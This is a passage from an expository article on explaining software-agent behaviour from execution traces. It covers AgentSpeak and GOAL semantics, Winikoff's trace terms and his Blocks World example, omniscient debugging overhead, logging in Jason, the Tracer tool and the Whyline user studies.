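# Explaining agent behaviour from execution traces: methods and limits

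## Agent programs, traces and explanations

An execution trace is a record of what a program did in one run, in order. Programmers have long read traces to find errors. Researchers also use them to explain to users and programmers why a software agent, a program that pursues goals and reacts to a changing environment on its own, acted as it did. This approach suits agents written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, because the running program already holds the contents of a good explanation as data. Agents that run on large language models also leave logs of their tool calls and written reasoning, but their behaviour is harder to explain.

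### How a BDI agent chooses what to do

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, chooses plans for its goals according to its current beliefs. Its programmer writes the plans in advance. Working out a plan from first principles takes a great deal of computation, and a system that must act within tight time limits often cannot afford it, so the running agent only selects from a library. Georgeff and Lansky introduced this design in 1987 with their Procedural Reasoning System, and in 1996 Rao condensed it into a small logic-based programming language, AgentSpeak. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, illustrate the language with an agent that books concert tickets by telephone. One of its plans looks roughly like this:

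```
+!book_tickets(A,V) : not busy(phone) <-
    ?phone_number(V,N); call(N); ... ; !choose_seats(A,V).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the event that the plan handles. Here the event is the addition of a goal to book tickets for artist A at venue V (the plus sign marks an addition, and the exclamation mark marks a goal to achieve). The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, which must hold before the agent can use the plan. In this case, the phone must not be busy. The rest is the body, a sequence of steps. The agent looks up the venue's number N among its beliefs, calls it, follows a booking procedure (represented by the dots), and finally adopts the subgoal of choosing seats. A separate plan creates the booking goal. Its trigger is the announcement of a concert, and its context condition is that the agent likes the artist.

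"Belief" and "goal" are technical terms in this setting. The belief base is the set of facts that the agent currently holds true, and the agent believes whatever follows from that set. Vieira and colleagues contrast this with earlier standards for messages between agents, which defined a message by the beliefs and intentions of its sender and receiver, although nobody had a general way to check whether a given piece of software had beliefs or intentions. The AgentSpeak definitions make this check possible, but only for AgentSpeak programs.

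Two details of these definitions matter when explaining an agent's behaviour. The condition `not busy(phone)` holds whenever the belief base does not support `busy(phone)`, so it also holds for an agent that has never checked the line. Each belief can also be labelled with its source, which may be perception, a message from a named agent or the agent's own notes. A programmer can therefore write a rescue plan that is available only if the agent itself has seen the drowning person, so a passer-by's report alone is not enough.

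The interpreter, which is the software that runs the agent program, works in a cycle. Suppose that the agent has seen a poster for a concert by Ada at the Odeon, and that the goal of booking tickets has just come up. The new goal joins a set of pending events. After dealing with any incoming messages, the interpreter takes one event from the set and compares it with the trigger of every plan in the library. Plans whose triggers match are relevant, and the match fills in the variables, so that A becomes Ada and V becomes the Odeon. A relevant plan is also applicable if its context condition follows from the belief base. For a plan library *ps*, an event *te* and a belief base *bs*, the two definitions are, in slightly simplified notation:

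```
relevant(ps, te)  = { (p, θ)    | p ∈ ps     and  te ⊨ trigger(p)θ }
applicable(bs, R) = { (p, θ'∘θ) | (p, θ) ∈ R and  bs ⊨ context(p)θθ' }
```

R is the set of relevant plans, θ and θ' are substitutions of values for variables, and ⊨ means "has as a logical consequence".

The interpreter then picks one applicable plan and adds it to the agent's intentions, the plans the agent has adopted and is carrying out. If the goal came from a plan already in progress, the new plan goes on top of that one, so an intention is a stack of partly finished plans. The interpreter then picks one intention, carries out one step of it and starts the cycle again. The phone call happens in a later cycle than the choice of plan. The interpreter checks the context condition only when it chooses the plan, so the agent still makes the call if the line becomes busy in the meantime. An explanation of the call therefore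 has to refer to what the agent believed when the interpreter chose the plan.

AgentSpeak's cycle does not fix which event to handle, which applicable plan to adopt or which intention to advance. The programmer supplies a selection function for each of these choices. A choice point is a point in a run where the language allowed more than one continuation, and most explanations concern choice points.

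### What a trace records, and what a semantics adds

Ancona, Daoui and colleagues reviewed the literature in *The Secret Life of Traces* and found that research fields differ on what a trace must contain and even on what to call it. Machine learning researchers use the term "event sequences", while process mining researchers use "event logs". The paper proposes a common form in which each element pairs a state of the system with a "changer", the thing that altered that state, though either half may be missing. Runtime verification, which checks a running system against a specification of permitted behaviour, can work with changers alone, but explanation usually needs states too. For example, to explain why an agent went to a restaurant, a log must record more than the visit itself, such as that the agent was hungry and the fridge was empty.

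For BDI agents, the richer log must include the agent's beliefs and its choices of plan. Ancona and colleagues added this logging to Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, and ran it on a simple robot that looks for garbage on a grid and carries it to a second robot for burning. The log of the third reasoning cycle begins with the robot's belief base, including the positions of both robots, followed by its plan library. It then records the robot's new perceptions, that it has moved one square and that there is garbage where it now stands. These produce two events, the change of position and the appearance of garbage. The interpreter selects each event in that order, looking for relevant plans each time, and then ends the cycle.

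Even this detailed log does not record why the interpreter moved from the first event to the second. The reason can be inferred from the language's operational semantics, a set of rules that define exactly which step a program can take from each state. In the rules that Vieira and colleagues give for AgentSpeak, the interpreter returns directly from searching for relevant plans to selecting an event only when the search finds nothing. If Jason follows this rule, a reader can conclude that the robot had no plan for a change of position.

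A log of one run records a single path, while the semantics defines all the paths the program could have taken. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, bases his method of explanation on this reading of the semantics. By comparing the log with the rules, a reader can see which other steps were open at each point and which conditions made the actual step possible. A log of the booking agent might show a poster, a telephone call and a rise in the room temperature, but the order of the entries would not separate the influences on the call from the coincidences. From the rules and the plan library, the reader can work out that the call required the booking goal, the absence of a belief that the phone was busy, and a successful search for the number, and that none of these conditions involved the temperature.

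This depends on a state that people can read. Ancona and colleagues show that a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, also fits their general form of a trace. The prompts the model gives itself are the changers. But the state consists of the network's neurons and parameters, which they describe as extremely complex and not inspectable.

### Fault, cause and reason

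Someone who asks why an agent did something may want to know the fault in the code, the cause of the action or the agent's reason for it. One of Winikoff's examples shows how much these answers can differ. A simulated agent searches four rooms for coloured blocks and delivers them to a drop zone in a fixed order of red, yellow, then blue. It delivers the red and yellow blocks correctly. It then picks up a blue block but, instead of delivering it, walks to a second blue block and tries to pick that up too. The attempt fails because the agent can hold only one block at a time.

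Several conditions in the run caused the attempt. The agent had the goal of delivering blocks, and its plan for fetching a block was applicable because the next colour due was blue, the second block was blue and the agent was not holding that block. The agent had also walked to the block successfully. The reason, as a person would give it on the agent's behalf, is that the agent needed a blue block and believed that this was one.

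The fault is a single term in the context condition of the fetching plan. The programmer required that the agent not be holding the block it is about to fetch, but should have required that it not be holding any block. The mistake did no harm with red and yellow, because there was only one block of each colour and the agent was already holding it. It caused a failure with blue because there were two blue blocks. Every step in the trace followed the rules of the language and the program as written, so no entry in the trace is the fault. To judge the condition wrong, one has to compare it with what the programmer meant, which the trace does not record. Winikoff makes a related distinction between testing, which looks for failures such as the useless attempt to pick up a block, and debugging, which looks for the fault behind them.

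Cause and reason are harder to keep apart, since the word "why" covers both. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. It takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics alone, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be. In a BDI agent the two kinds of answer overlap unusually closely, because the beliefs and goals one would cite as the agent's reasons are also the data the interpreter used to choose the plan. But some causes are not reasons. In Winikoff's version of AgentSpeak, the interpreter by default takes the first applicable plan in the library, so the order of the plans partly causes what the agent does, yet few people would accept that order as the agent's reason.

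### Fact and foil

According to Miller, people who ask a "why" question want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They usually leave the alternative unspoken. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil may be that she leaves the door closed, that she opens the window or that Michael opens the door, and each calls for a different answer. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected the door to stay closed, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would be an equally good reason to do that.

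Different foils can also point to different parts of an agent program. The booking agent called the Odeon rather than ignoring the concert because it likes Ada, which is the context condition of the plan that created the goal. It called then rather than later because of the state of the phone, which is part of the context condition of the booking plan.

A foil makes the explainer's task smaller. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose argument Miller adopts, holds that the explainer need only cite what differs between fact and foil, not the causes they share. In Miller's example, a program that classifies pictures of arthropods can justify "beetle rather than spider" by pointing to six legs, even though bees and flies also have six. Filling in a missing foil with "rather than not doing it" doesn't make the task smaller, because a full answer to that question has to list every cause. People often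 ask only "why did you do X?", and a tool must then ask for the foil or guess it.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also cites, argue that some questions concern a plain fact and have no foil. They argue that people typically ask such questions when they are curious how something came about, and that the answer should give an unbroken chain of causes. They associate contrastive questions with surprise.

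A foil is an outcome that did not occur, whereas a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something earlier had been different. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which give the reason the fact occurred and the foil did not, from counterfactual explanations, which identify past events that would have brought the foil about. If the foil is a later call by the booking agent, a counterfactual explanation is that the agent would have called later if it had believed the phone was busy.

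Most debugging also begins with surprise. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) points out that programmers typically notice a defect because the program behaves unexpectedly, and that they must explain this behaviour to locate the defect. The programmer's expectation is the foil and the observed behaviour is the fact. Agent behaviour is hard to explain because agent programs do several things at once, in changing surroundings, and try other plans when one fails. Debugging tools already let programmers record a run, pause it and inspect the agent's state, but Winikoff found that they gave little help in navigating the resulting mass of information. In his example, the faulty condition was that the agent not be holding the second blue block, and this had been true since the run began. A programmer who searched the steps just before the failure for the moment the condition became true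 would not have found it.

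## How a run becomes a trace

To record the beliefs behind an agent's choices, a tracing tool has to detect when the agent makes a choice and what its options are. The operational semantics determines both, so Winikoff builds the recording into the semantics. In his version of AgentSpeak, each rule that lets a program take a step also produces a short record of that step, called a trace term. The trace of a run consists of these terms.

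### Rules and trace terms

The rules apply to a configuration ⟨B, P⟩, where B is the belief base and P is whatever remains of the plan body that the agent is carrying out. A step in a plan body can be a test of a condition (?c), an action (A), the addition or deletion of a belief (+b or −b), or the posting of an event (!e), which sets a subgoal. Every step ends in success, written ✓, or failure, written ✗. The rules for everything except posted events are short:

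| Step | Condition | New configuration | Trace term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ?c | c follows from B | ⟨B, ✓⟩ | test✓(c) |
| ?c | c does not follow from B | ⟨B, ✗⟩ | test✗(c) |
| A | A's precondition follows from B | ⟨B′, ✓⟩ | act✓(A, B, B′) |
| A | A's precondition does not follow from B | ⟨B, ✗⟩ | act✗(A, B) |
| +b | none | ⟨B ∪ {b}, ✓⟩ | addb(b, B, B ∪ {b}) |
| −b | none | ⟨B \ {b}, ✓⟩ | delb(b, B, B \ {b}) |

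The term for a successful action contains the belief base before the action and the belief base after it, B′. A test does not change the beliefs, so its term needs only the condition. Each term also includes a number that increases during the run, so that readers can distinguish two executions of the same action.

AgentSpeak programs do not include the conditions under which their actions work. Winikoff therefore adds a separate specification of the environment, which gives a precondition and a set of effects for each action. The effects include what the agent perceives. For example, entering a room adds beliefs about the colours of the blocks in it. Changes that the agent did not cause have to be listed as effects of one of its actions. Such a specification is convenient in a simulation, but there is none for a physical gripper that sometimes slips, so a recorder would have to take the outcome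 of each action from the sensors.

Posted events need more machinery. The interpreter collects the bodies of all applicable plans, with their variables filled in, into a set Δ. It selects one of them, by default the first in program order, and keeps the others in reserve. Winikoff writes P ▷ Δ for a plan body P with the bodies in Δ as backups. These equations cover what happens as steps succeed or fail:

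```
select(Δ) = P ▷ (Δ without P)      select(∅) = ✗
✓ ; S     = S                      ✗ ; S     = ✗
✓ ▷ Δ     = ✓                      ✗ ▷ Δ     = select(Δ)
```

An event fails if it has no applicable plan. When a step in a sequence succeeds, the agent continues with the remaining steps S, but if the step fails, the agent cancels them. If the whole plan body fails, the agent selects one of the backup plans, which it discards if the body succeeds.

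When a plan fails, the agent does not undo what the plan did, so a backup plan starts from the belief base that the failed plan left behind. The interpreter checked the backup's context condition earlier, when the agent posted the event, so the condition may no longer be true. Winikoff notes that only some BDI platforms check all the context conditions in advance. On a platform that checks them again after a failure, the trace would need a new set of applicable plans for each retry.

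Winikoff uses a variant of the rule for events that runs a subgoal until it succeeds or fails and then packs the result into a single term, call(Δ, B, B′, Tr′). Here B and B′ are the belief bases before and after the subgoal, and Tr′ is the subgoal's entire trace, which may contain further call terms. If the rule simply replaced an event with the selected plan body, the trace would be one flat list, with no marks showing where the work on a subgoal began or ended. To explain a step, one first needs the event that the step served and the plans that could have handled that event, both of which are in the call term that encloses the step.

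In this variant, each subgoal has to finish before anything else can happen, but agents often switch between several intentions. Winikoff's semantics has a rule for this, but he leaves debugging concurrent intentions to future work, along with plans that respond to new beliefs instead of new goals.

### The Blocks World run

Winikoff's example is the agent that tries to pick up a second blue block. It runs in a single-agent version of Blocks World for Teams, a simulated environment of rooms, corridors and coloured blocks. Its program has five plans, all handling the event `deliver`. The names on the left are labels, not part of the program.

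```
finish    +!deliver : nextColour(done)
             <- +done
fetch     +!deliver : colour(B,C) & nextColour(C) & not holding(B)
             <- gotoBlock(B); pickUp; !deliver
carry     +!deliver : holding(B) & colour(B,C) & nextColour(C)
             <- goto(dropzone); putDown; !deliver
discard   +!deliver : holding(B) & colour(B,C) & not nextColour(C)
             <- putDown; !deliver
explore   +!deliver : place(P) & not beenthere(P)
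             <- goto(P); !deliver
```

Rooms 1 to 4 contain a red block b1, two blue blocks b2 and b3, and a yellow block b4, in that order. The agent has to deliver red, then yellow, then blue. The action `pickUp` has the precondition that the agent is at a block and is not holding one. The run has 19 numbered steps:

| Steps | Plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explore | The agent goes to room 1 and sees b1 (red) |
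| 2–5 | fetch, carry | It picks up b1 and puts it down at the drop zone |
| 6–8 | explore | It visits rooms 2, 3 and 4 |
| 9–12 | fetch, carry | It picks up b4 (yellow) and delivers it |
| 13–14 | fetch | It goes to b3 (blue) and picks it up |
| 15 | | It posts `deliver` again |
| 16–17 | fetch | It goes to b2 (blue) and tries to pick it up, but fails |
| 18–19 | carry | It takes b3 to the drop zone and puts it down |

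Every step in Winikoff's list is an action except step 15, which is a posted event. The full trace contains more posted events, because every plan except *finish* ends by posting `deliver` again. According to the program, the agent posts `deliver` eleven times in this run, each time from inside the plan that handles the previous posting, so the call term for step 15 is nested inside nine others.

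When the agent posts `deliver` at step 15, its belief base, B₀, includes `holding(b3)`, `colour(b3,blue)`, `colour(b2,blue)` and `nextColour(blue)`, and the agent has been in every room. Under the rules, *finish* is not applicable because a blue block is still due, *discard* is not applicable because b3 is the right colour, and *explore* is not applicable because there are no unvisited rooms. *Fetch* is applicable for b2, which is blue and which the agent is not holding, and *carry* is applicable for b3. Δ therefore contains *fetch* for b2 and *carry* for b3, and the interpreter selects *fetch* because it comes earlier in the program.

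The precondition of `gotoBlock(b2)` is that b2 is still undelivered. It holds, so step 16 yields act✓(gotoBlock(b2), B₀, B₁), where B₁ is B₀ with `atBlock(b2)` added. At step 17 the agent is at a block, but B₁ still contains `holding(b3)`. The precondition of `pickUp` fails, and the step yields act✗(pickUp, B₁). The failure cancels the last step of *fetch*, and the interpreter turns to the backup, *carry* for b3, whose two actions are steps 18 and 19. That plan then posts `deliver` once more, and since no colour is due any longer, *finish* adds the belief `done`. If the numbering continues to 21, the whole term is:

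```
call15( {fetch b2, carry b3}, B0, B4,
    act✓16( gotoBlock(b2), B0, B1 ) ;
    act✗17( pickUp, B1 ) ;
    act✓18( goto(dropzone), B1, B2 ) ;
    act✓19( putDown, B2, B3 ) ;
    call20( {finish}, B3, B4, addb21( done, B3, B4 ) ) )
```

In Winikoff's implementation the numbers are larger and have gaps, with 12142 for the event at step 15 and 12146 for the failed action.

The agent eventually delivers all three blocks. Someone who checked only the final state would find nothing wrong, because the backup plan made up for the failure. The call term records the failed action, and also that *carry* was applicable from the moment the agent posted the event.

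Step 13 exposes a weakness in the prototype. By the definition of Δ, *fetch* was applicable there for both b2 and b3, and the agent chose b3. Winikoff acknowledges that his implementation does not yet correctly handle several applicable instances of one plan.

### States and changers

Winikoff's terms presuppose a language with plans and beliefs. The definition that Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2026 also covers systems that have neither. In their account a trace has three parts:

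```
⟨ run event, [(state0, changer0), ..., (staten, changern)], final state ⟩
```

The run event starts the system. The final state is listed separately from the state-changer pairs because no changer follows it. Each system has a relation that maps every state-changer pair to the set of possible next states, and each state that follows a pair in the trace must belong to that pair's set. The set can have several members, which allows for choice and chance. For an AgentSpeak agent, the run event is the set of initial goals. The state consists of the agent's beliefs, plans, intentions, and queues of events and messages. The changers include actions, belief updates, tests and goals.

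If the state contains only beliefs, steps 16 to 18 of the Blocks World run become (B₀, gotoBlock(b2)), (B₁, pickUp) and (B₁, goto(dropzone)) in this form. The list is more compact than Winikoff's terms because it records the belief base only at the start of each step. But it does not show that `pickUp` failed, since an action that succeeded without changing any belief would look the same. It also does not group the steps under the event they served. Adding the intentions to the state, as Ancona and colleagues do for AgentSpeak, restores both pieces of information, because a reader can then see *carry* replace the *fetch* plan.

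Runtime verification does not need the states, so Ancona and colleagues filter the log of a Jason agent down to changers such as new perceptions, messages and actions. They pass these to a monitor during the run or afterwards, which reports that the specification holds, that the agent has violated it or that the evidence is inconclusive. In their design for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the trace contains only states. The agent's own interpreter produces no changers because an external learning program receives each state with a reward and sends back the next action.

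Explanation needs states as well as changers, but a tool does not have to store every state. AgentSpeaX, the explainer that Ancona and colleagues are developing for Jason, takes time-stamped changers as input. If the changers include every belief update, a program can work out the beliefs at any point from the earlier updates. Most practical recorders rely on some version of this.

### Why a rerun may not show the same bug

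The traditional way to examine an earlier state of a program is to run it again and pause it sooner. That works if the program does the same thing every time. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, explain why agent programs usually don't. The environment changes independently of the program, agents run in parallel with no strict order among their steps, and a single agent may make random choices. GOAL, the rule-based agent language they use, can evaluate an agent's rules in random order. In a small example from their *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs* (2017), an agent achieves the same goal through different actions in different runs, so a pause at a fixed line of code may miss the moment the developer wants to examine.

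Omniscient debugging avoids the rerun by recording a run so that the programmer can move to any moment in it, forwards or backwards. Such tools have existed for Java and Smalltalk since the early 2000s, but they slow a program down by a factor of 2 to 300, and a single trace can take up tens of gigabytes. Koeman and colleagues expected recording to add less overhead for agent programs. A recorder for an agent language can be limited to perceptions, messages, and changes in beliefs and goals, whereas a Java recorder has to follow every assignment and method call.

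They tested this on a GOAL program with four agents that control characters in the fast-moving game Unreal Tournament. They counted how many decision cycles the agents completed in one minute, averaged over ten runs at each level of recording:

| What the tool records | Cycles per minute, four agents | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Perceptions and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
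| The same, plus changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus locations in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The complete state each time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Record-replay saves only the perceptions and messages an agent receives, which adds almost no overhead. The tool can later restart the agent and feed it the same inputs at the right times. But going back a single step means restarting the agent and repeating nearly the whole run. Replaying a one-minute run took about 2.5 seconds. The replay also departs from the original as soon as the agent makes a random choice. Some of these choices occur inside the logic language that GOAL uses to represent beliefs, usually Prolog, where the GOAL interpreter cannot record them.

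The tool therefore also stores each change to the agent's beliefs and goals. It can then move through a run by applying or reversing the changes, without rerunning the agent, and it covers the whole minute in about half a second. It has to store the actual change rather than the instruction that the agent executed. If an agent adds a belief it already holds, nothing changes, but reversing the instruction would delete the belief. The recording code must also be part of the interpreter, because GOAL automatically removes a goal once the agent has achieved it, and no line of the program corresponds to the removal.

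A change in the agent's state does not show which line of code produced it, since many paths through a program can lead to the same state. The final version of the tool therefore also records each source location that the run passes through, stored as a number to save space. With all of this recorded, the agents completed about 10 per cent fewer cycles than with no recording. Even the fastest of the earlier Java tools roughly doubled the running time, although the comparison is inexact because each research group measured its own programs. The last row of the table shows the overhead of recording complete states. An implementation of Winikoff's semantics that copied every belief base in full would have a similar overhead. Winikoff recommends his simplest recording method, an extended interpreter written in AgentSpeak, only for prototypes and small programs.

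Koeman and colleagues help programmers navigate a recorded run by displaying it as a table, with a row for each kind of belief, goal or action and a column for each step. Clicking on a cell restores the state at that step. In their example, a test required that an agent with the goal of holding a block, and the belief that it was at that block, would eventually pick it up. When the test failed, the developer filtered the recorded run for states with this goal and belief, stepped through the code from there, and found that some decision rules were in the wrong order. As of 2017, Koeman and colleagues had not tried the display with users.

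### Whether recording changes the run

Even a 10 per cent slowdown could matter, because an agent that runs more slowly may encounter a different situation, and a bug could disappear whenever the recorder is on. Koeman and colleagues checked for this using GOAL programs and tests that pairs of first-year students had written for Blocks World for Teams. Of the programs, 84 had a single agent and 42 had three agents.

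For each program, they first ran the tests 100 times without recording to collect the possible failures. Then, in ten sessions with recording off and ten with it on, they counted the runs needed to see all those failures again. The experiment took almost 23,000 runs and about 330 hours. Single-agent programs always needed only one run, while three-agent programs needed 11 on average and a few needed as many as 300. Every failure reappeared with recording on, and no new ones appeared. The two conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.43).

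The numbers for the three-agent programs are good evidence that rerunning is a slow way to debug. The evidence that recording is harmless is weaker. The experiment did not detect a significant difference, but this does not show that there is none. Koeman and colleagues also excluded a few programs that needed more than 500 runs, as well as failures caused by a test running out of time, because these failures did not recur consistently. If a recorder slows the agents down, time-outs should be among the first things affected. The student programs also ran in a fairly static environment, while the 10 per cent slowdown occurred in a much faster one.

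### Recording Jason agents

Jason had a recording mechanism before 2017, but *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* reports that it appeared to keep a snapshot of the agent's full state after every cycle and that its memory use grew quickly. Ancona and colleagues instead add logging by extending two Java classes in the Jason interpreter. `Agent` contains the methods an agent uses to make decisions, such as selecting an event, and `AgArch` runs the reasoning cycle around them. The extended versions, `LoggedAgent` and `LoggedAgArch`, also write a line to the log whenever the agent perceives something or selects an event, a plan or an intention.

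Each line contains a timestamp, the class and method that produced the line, and the data. In the log of the garbage-collecting robot, all the lines from one cycle have the same timestamp, to the second, so only their position in the file shows their order. The AgentSpeak program needs no changes, so its programmer cannot forget to add a logging statement.

The robot's log contains the full belief base and plan library, so it is closer to a snapshot than to GOAL's list of changes. Ancona and colleagues suggest filtering out information that isn't needed for a given task. Their logger is a proof of concept that they have not yet evaluated in a complete system.

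In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari work from a log of changes. They cite their earlier paper, *Event Sourcing in Jason* (2024), for how to reconstruct an agent's state from its recorded events. The log must contain the addition and removal of beliefs and goals, plan selections, and actions. It must also contain each plan's trigger, context condition and body, which the interpreter records as it loads the program, so an explainer can recover the plan library too.

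One of their examples is a household robot that fetches beer. Early in the log, the robot comes to believe that there is beer in the fridge. Its owner asks for a beer, and the robot sets off. In the eighth cycle, the log records that the robot adds the belief `at(fridge)`, removes the belief `available(beer,fridge)`, and selects the plan for ordering more beer. No entry lists everything the robot believed when it chose that plan, but a program can reconstruct those beliefs by starting from an empty belief base and applying all the updates up to that point. The resulting belief base contains `at(fridge)` and lacks `available(beer,fridge)`, which are the two conditions in the context of the ordering plan. The method works only if every relevant change is logged, and Jason does not guarantee this for beliefs that the agent derives by rules.

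### Links inferred from a log

Many agents are ordinary Java or C++ programs that store beliefs and intentions as variables, with no interpreter that distinguishes them from other data. *Debugging Agent Behavior in an Implemented Agent System* (Lam and Barber, 2005) presents Tracer, a tool for such agents. A person first adds logging statements to the source code wherever the agent changes a belief or goal, forms an intention, acts, or sends or receives a message, and wherever an event occurs that could affect the agent. This takes only a general understanding of the program. In the paper's demonstration, the person who added the statements did not know the code well and asked its developer only high-level questions.

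Tracer uses rules to link log entries, either during the run or after it. If a belief appears after a message with the same subject and value, Tracer treats the message as a cause of the belief. If an action's name occurs in an earlier intention, Tracer treats the intention as the source of the action. For each new entry, it searches backwards for the most recent entry that fits a rule. The linked entries form a graph, and Tracer explains an action by following the links that lead into it.

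Lam and Barber demonstrated the tool on three simulated aircraft that had to watch 15 moving targets. Each aircraft chose its targets with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. At time step 14, one aircraft flew towards target 13. The graph connects this flight to an intention from step 2, before the aircraft received a series of messages from the other two between steps 3 and 5. Someone reading the log in order might think these messages had influenced the flight.

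The log was useful even without the links. It showed that the aircraft sometimes scanned for targets twice in one time step, although the simulation provided new data only once per step. The developer traced this to the simulation running faster than the agent, which then made up for the scans it had missed.

Jadex's *Chapter 7. BDI Tracer* describes a later tool, inspired by Lam's doctoral research, for a platform that does represent beliefs and goals explicitly. An adapter in front of each agent collects changes in its internal state and sends them to a separate tracer agent. This removes much of the need for hand-placed statements.

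Inferred links are less reliable than a record of the choice itself. In Winikoff's call term, Δ is the set of plans from which the interpreter actually selected. Tracer's links show only that two entries match according to a rule. One rule for the aircraft links each revision of an aircraft's target preferences to every belief acquired since the previous revision. The decision process may have ignored some of those beliefs, and the graph would look the same. Logging mistakes add to the uncertainty. Lam and Barber expect missing or misplaced logging statements to cause mismatches between the graph and the behaviour the developer expected, but a fault in the agent or a mistaken expectation can cause them too.

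## Answering "why did you do that?" from a trace

Programmers usually start debugging from something the program did, such as an agent trying to pick up a second block. But most debugging tools require them to choose a piece of code first, such as a line for a breakpoint, so they have to guess which code is responsible. Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010) that, in their earlier research, developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90 per cent of the time. They built the Whyline, a tool that lets programmers ask about the behaviour itself. Winikoff later adapted the idea to agent programs.

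### The Whyline

The first version of the Whyline worked with Alice, a programming environment for making interactive 3D worlds. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes how people use the tool. When something looks wrong, the user presses a "why" button. A menu offers "why did" and "why didn't", then the objects in the world, then the changes that happened or could have happened to each object. The tool builds the menu from the program and a record of the run, so users choose from questions that it can answer.

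In one of the paper's examples, a user named Ellen is making a Pac-Man game. Pac should shrink when a ghost that is chasing him touches him. He touches the ghost and doesn't shrink, so Ellen picks the question of why Pac did not resize. The tool draws a timeline showing the false condition and the events that set its values. Ellen sees that Pac had already eaten the big dot, which stops the ghost from chasing. She had misunderstood what happened in the run, and without the answer she might have searched for an error in a correct program.

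The first answer to a "why did" question goes back through at most two conditions, because Ko and Myers thought a longer one would be harder to read. The user can double-click an event in the timeline to see what caused it, and repeat this as far back as necessary.

They tested the tool with students in a master's programme in human-computer interaction, who had 90 minutes to build the Pac-Man game. Four students used plain Alice and five used Alice with the Whyline. On six occasions, a student in each group made the same error and saw the same failure. Diagnosing these six errors took 934 seconds in total without the Whyline and 120 seconds with it, a factor of 7.8. In one case, the students set Pac's size to zero, an instruction that Alice ignores. This error took 330 seconds to diagnose without the Whyline and 38 seconds with it. The students with the Whyline also completed more of the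 game, averaging 3.2 of its six parts, compared with 2.25 for those without it.

The "factor of 8" that later papers quote therefore comes from six pairs of diagnoses. The students without the tool took part in an earlier study, and Ko and Myers changed the tool between sessions with the participants who used it. The first of these participants could not ask "why didn't" questions, called the tool useless and got no help with any of his three questions. The fifth found it useful for all five of their questions. The results are promising but too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

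### The Java studies

The Java Whyline works from a recording of a finished run. Ko and Myers chose this design because developers often fix bugs together and could share recordings of a failure, and because debugging a live program while recording it would have added a lot of overhead. The user reproduces the problem, quits the program, moves a slider to the relevant moment and clicks on something on the screen. In one example, a painting program draws lines in the wrong colour. The user clicks on a black line and asks why it is black. The answer leads back to the instruction that created the colour, where the code reads the green slider's value for the blue component.

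In a first study, nine people used the Whyline on this bug after a tutorial of one or two minutes. They took a median of 4 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for 18 self-described expert Java developers who had worked on the same bug without it. Most of the nine described themselves as novices, and the novices tended to do better than the skilled programmers in the group. Ko and Myers explain that the novices asked why the line was black, while the skilled programmers first thought of a possible cause, such as an unhandled slider movement, and then looked for a question that would test it.

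In a better-controlled second study, *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009), Ko and Myers gave 20 software engineering students two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. The students had a median of 1.5 years of industry experience and 30 minutes for each bug. Half used the Whyline, and half used a breakpoint debugger with the same interface. The first bug required finding the code behind a checkbox. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three in the other group, and the Whyline users took half as long. The second bug caused a list to omit classes that shared a name with another class. Four Whyline users found its cause, and nobody in the other group did.

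Neither group could edit the program, although developers often investigate bugs by changing the code, and none of the students knew ArgoUML beforehand. The advantage might be smaller for developers working on their own code. The students also asked almost no "why didn't" questions, which had made up 68 per cent of the questions in earlier research on Alice. Ko and Myers could not tell whether the students did not need these questions or disliked waiting up to a minute for answers.

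On the second bug, even students who found the responsible code needed considerable time to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers say the tool helps with "finding the buggy method" but does not explain why the method is buggy, because it has no information about what the program is supposed to do.

### Hindriks's proposal for GOAL

In 2012, apparently without knowing about the Whyline, Hindriks proposed debugging agent programs through "why" questions. He argued that an agent's behaviour has two main sources in its program, the beliefs and goals from which it derives actions and the rules it evaluates to choose between actions. People also use beliefs and goals to explain what others do. A tool can therefore answer in terms of the programmer's own concepts, whereas the Whyline's answers consist of assignments, method calls and branches. The GOAL project's page *Self-Explaining Cognitive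 Agents* mentions an earlier example of debugging with explanations, the early medical expert system Mycin, whose explanations mainly helped its developers find errors in its reasoning.

A GOAL rule connects a condition directly to a response. According to Winikoff, Hindriks explains an action by the condition of the rule that applied and the action's precondition. Suppose a GOAL agent has a rule to pick up a block whenever it wants to hold the block and believes it is at the block. The explanation for picking up the block is that the agent had this goal and belief and was not already holding something. Hindriks explains a belief either as part of the agent's fixed domain knowledge or as the result of an earlier change.

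This is enough when the agent acts as soon as it applies a rule. But in AgentSpeak, the interpreter may choose a plan long before the agent reaches a given step in it, and may choose it only because another plan failed. Hindriks also described his answers informally and does not seem to have implemented them. Winikoff set out to define the answers formally for plans with several steps, subgoals and backups, and to write a program that computes them.

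### Explanations as earlier choice points

Winikoff starts from the general principle that an explanation of an agent's action is an earlier point in the actual run where the semantics allowed a choice, and where a different choice would not have led to that action.

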